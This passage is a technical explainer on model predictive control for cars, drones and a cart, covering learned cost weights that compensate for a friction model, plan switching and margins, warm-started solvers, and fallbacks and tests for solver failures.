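On the full-size car, the learned weights on yaw rate and sideslip were about 100 times the hand-tuned ones on average. Zhang and colleagues plausibly suggest that the large weights keep the car from rotating or sliding much, so that it stays stable when it reaches a puddle. Neither the cost map nor the planner receives friction as an input, so the policy can't adjust for a puddle in advance and has to drive in a way that keeps the car stable if it hits one.

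But the weights don't reflect the task, which was to drive fast without spinning. A low yaw rate has no value of its own in a race. The large weights compensate for the planner's model, which overestimates the grip on a wet road. If an engineer later corrected the model's friction, the same weights might make the car too cautious.

Changing the weights directly would test the interpretation. In simulation, one could reset only the yaw-rate and sideslip weights to their hand-tuned values and check whether the car spins. A second experiment would multiply those two weights by 100 in the hand-tuned controller and change nothing else. If that controller also got through the puddles, the interpretation would be right, and two constants could replace much of what the network does.

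### When the plan switches

A planner can change its behaviour abruptly even when its parameters are constant. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left at a cost of 10.0 or on the right at a cost of 10.1, and sensor noise changes each cost by up to 0.2. A controller that always takes the lower-cost plan may switch sides repeatedly as it approaches the obstacle. Requiring the new plan's cost to be lower by more than 0.5 prevents these switches, because the noisy costs can't differ by more than that. However, it also makes the car react later when switching would be better.

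Most solvers also reduce switching by starting from the previous plan, shifted by one step, which usually keeps them on the same route. Zhang and colleagues do this during training. However, the action then depends on the previous plan as well as the current state, so the same state can lead to different actions. Solving from one state with several different previous plans tests for this.

Starting from the previous plan can also trap the solver on a poor route. In *AC4MPC*, Reiter, Ghezzi and colleagues solve each planning problem twice in parallel, from different initial guesses. One guess comes from simulating a trained actor network, which may lead to a better route than the old plan. Their results don't require either solve to find the best possible plan. They demonstrate the method on a small example and on overtaking in simulated traffic. Another option is to start several solvers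 from random guesses and keep the plan with the lowest objective value. These methods can increase switching if the controller always takes the plan with the lowest value, so they work best with a margin like the one above.

An assessor can detect switches in test data by comparing each plan with the previous one over the steps they share. The cart's plan changes only from a push of 0.3 to 0.36. A much larger change without a matching change in the measured state means that the solver has changed routes or the cost map's output has jumped. Logging the cost weights with the plans shows which happened. Some jumps are intentional, such as when the drone passes a gate and the next one becomes its target.

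### When the solver fails

A generic network always returns an action, although not always a sensible one. A planner can also fail to return a plan at all, because no plan meets the constraints, time runs out, or a numerical error occurs. Adding slack to the state constraints removes most failures caused by constraints that no plan can meet.

The risk of running out of time grows with the horizon. In Romero and colleagues' drone planner, solve times had a spread of 1.1 milliseconds with a two-step horizon and 14.5 milliseconds with a five-step horizon. A controller with that much variation needs a time limit far above its average solve time, or a fallback for the slow cases.

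The simplest fallback is to apply the next action from the last good plan. If the cart's planner fails at a gap of 0.6, the cart pushes 0.3 instead of 0.36 and performs only slightly worse. It does worse still if someone has just bumped the cart, because the old plan doesn't account for the bump. The fallback also runs out quickly, because a two-step plan has only one action left after the first. With a terminal constraint, the remaining actions at least lead to a state from which the machine can stay safe, if the model is right.

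After that, a simpler controller has to take over. A car on an empty road can brake in its lane, but a drone can't just switch off its rotors, so it needs a controller that levels it and holds its height. A trained network could also serve as the backup, since it responds quickly and needs no solver, but solvers often fail in unusual situations, where a network is also least reliable.

If the solver stops early and returns a plan that looks normal, the failure can go unnoticed. Before applying the first action, the controller can run the planned actions through the model and check that the resulting states match the plan and stay within the limits. This check takes much less time than solving the planning problem.

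The fallback needs its own test, because it may never run in ordinary trials. An assessor can block the solver's output for one step, then for two, five and ten, and record what the machine does. The blocked steps should include the middle of a corner, the moment after a gust and the last point at which the machine can still avoid an obstacle. Choosing moments at random would make the test too lenient, because most would fall on easy stretches.
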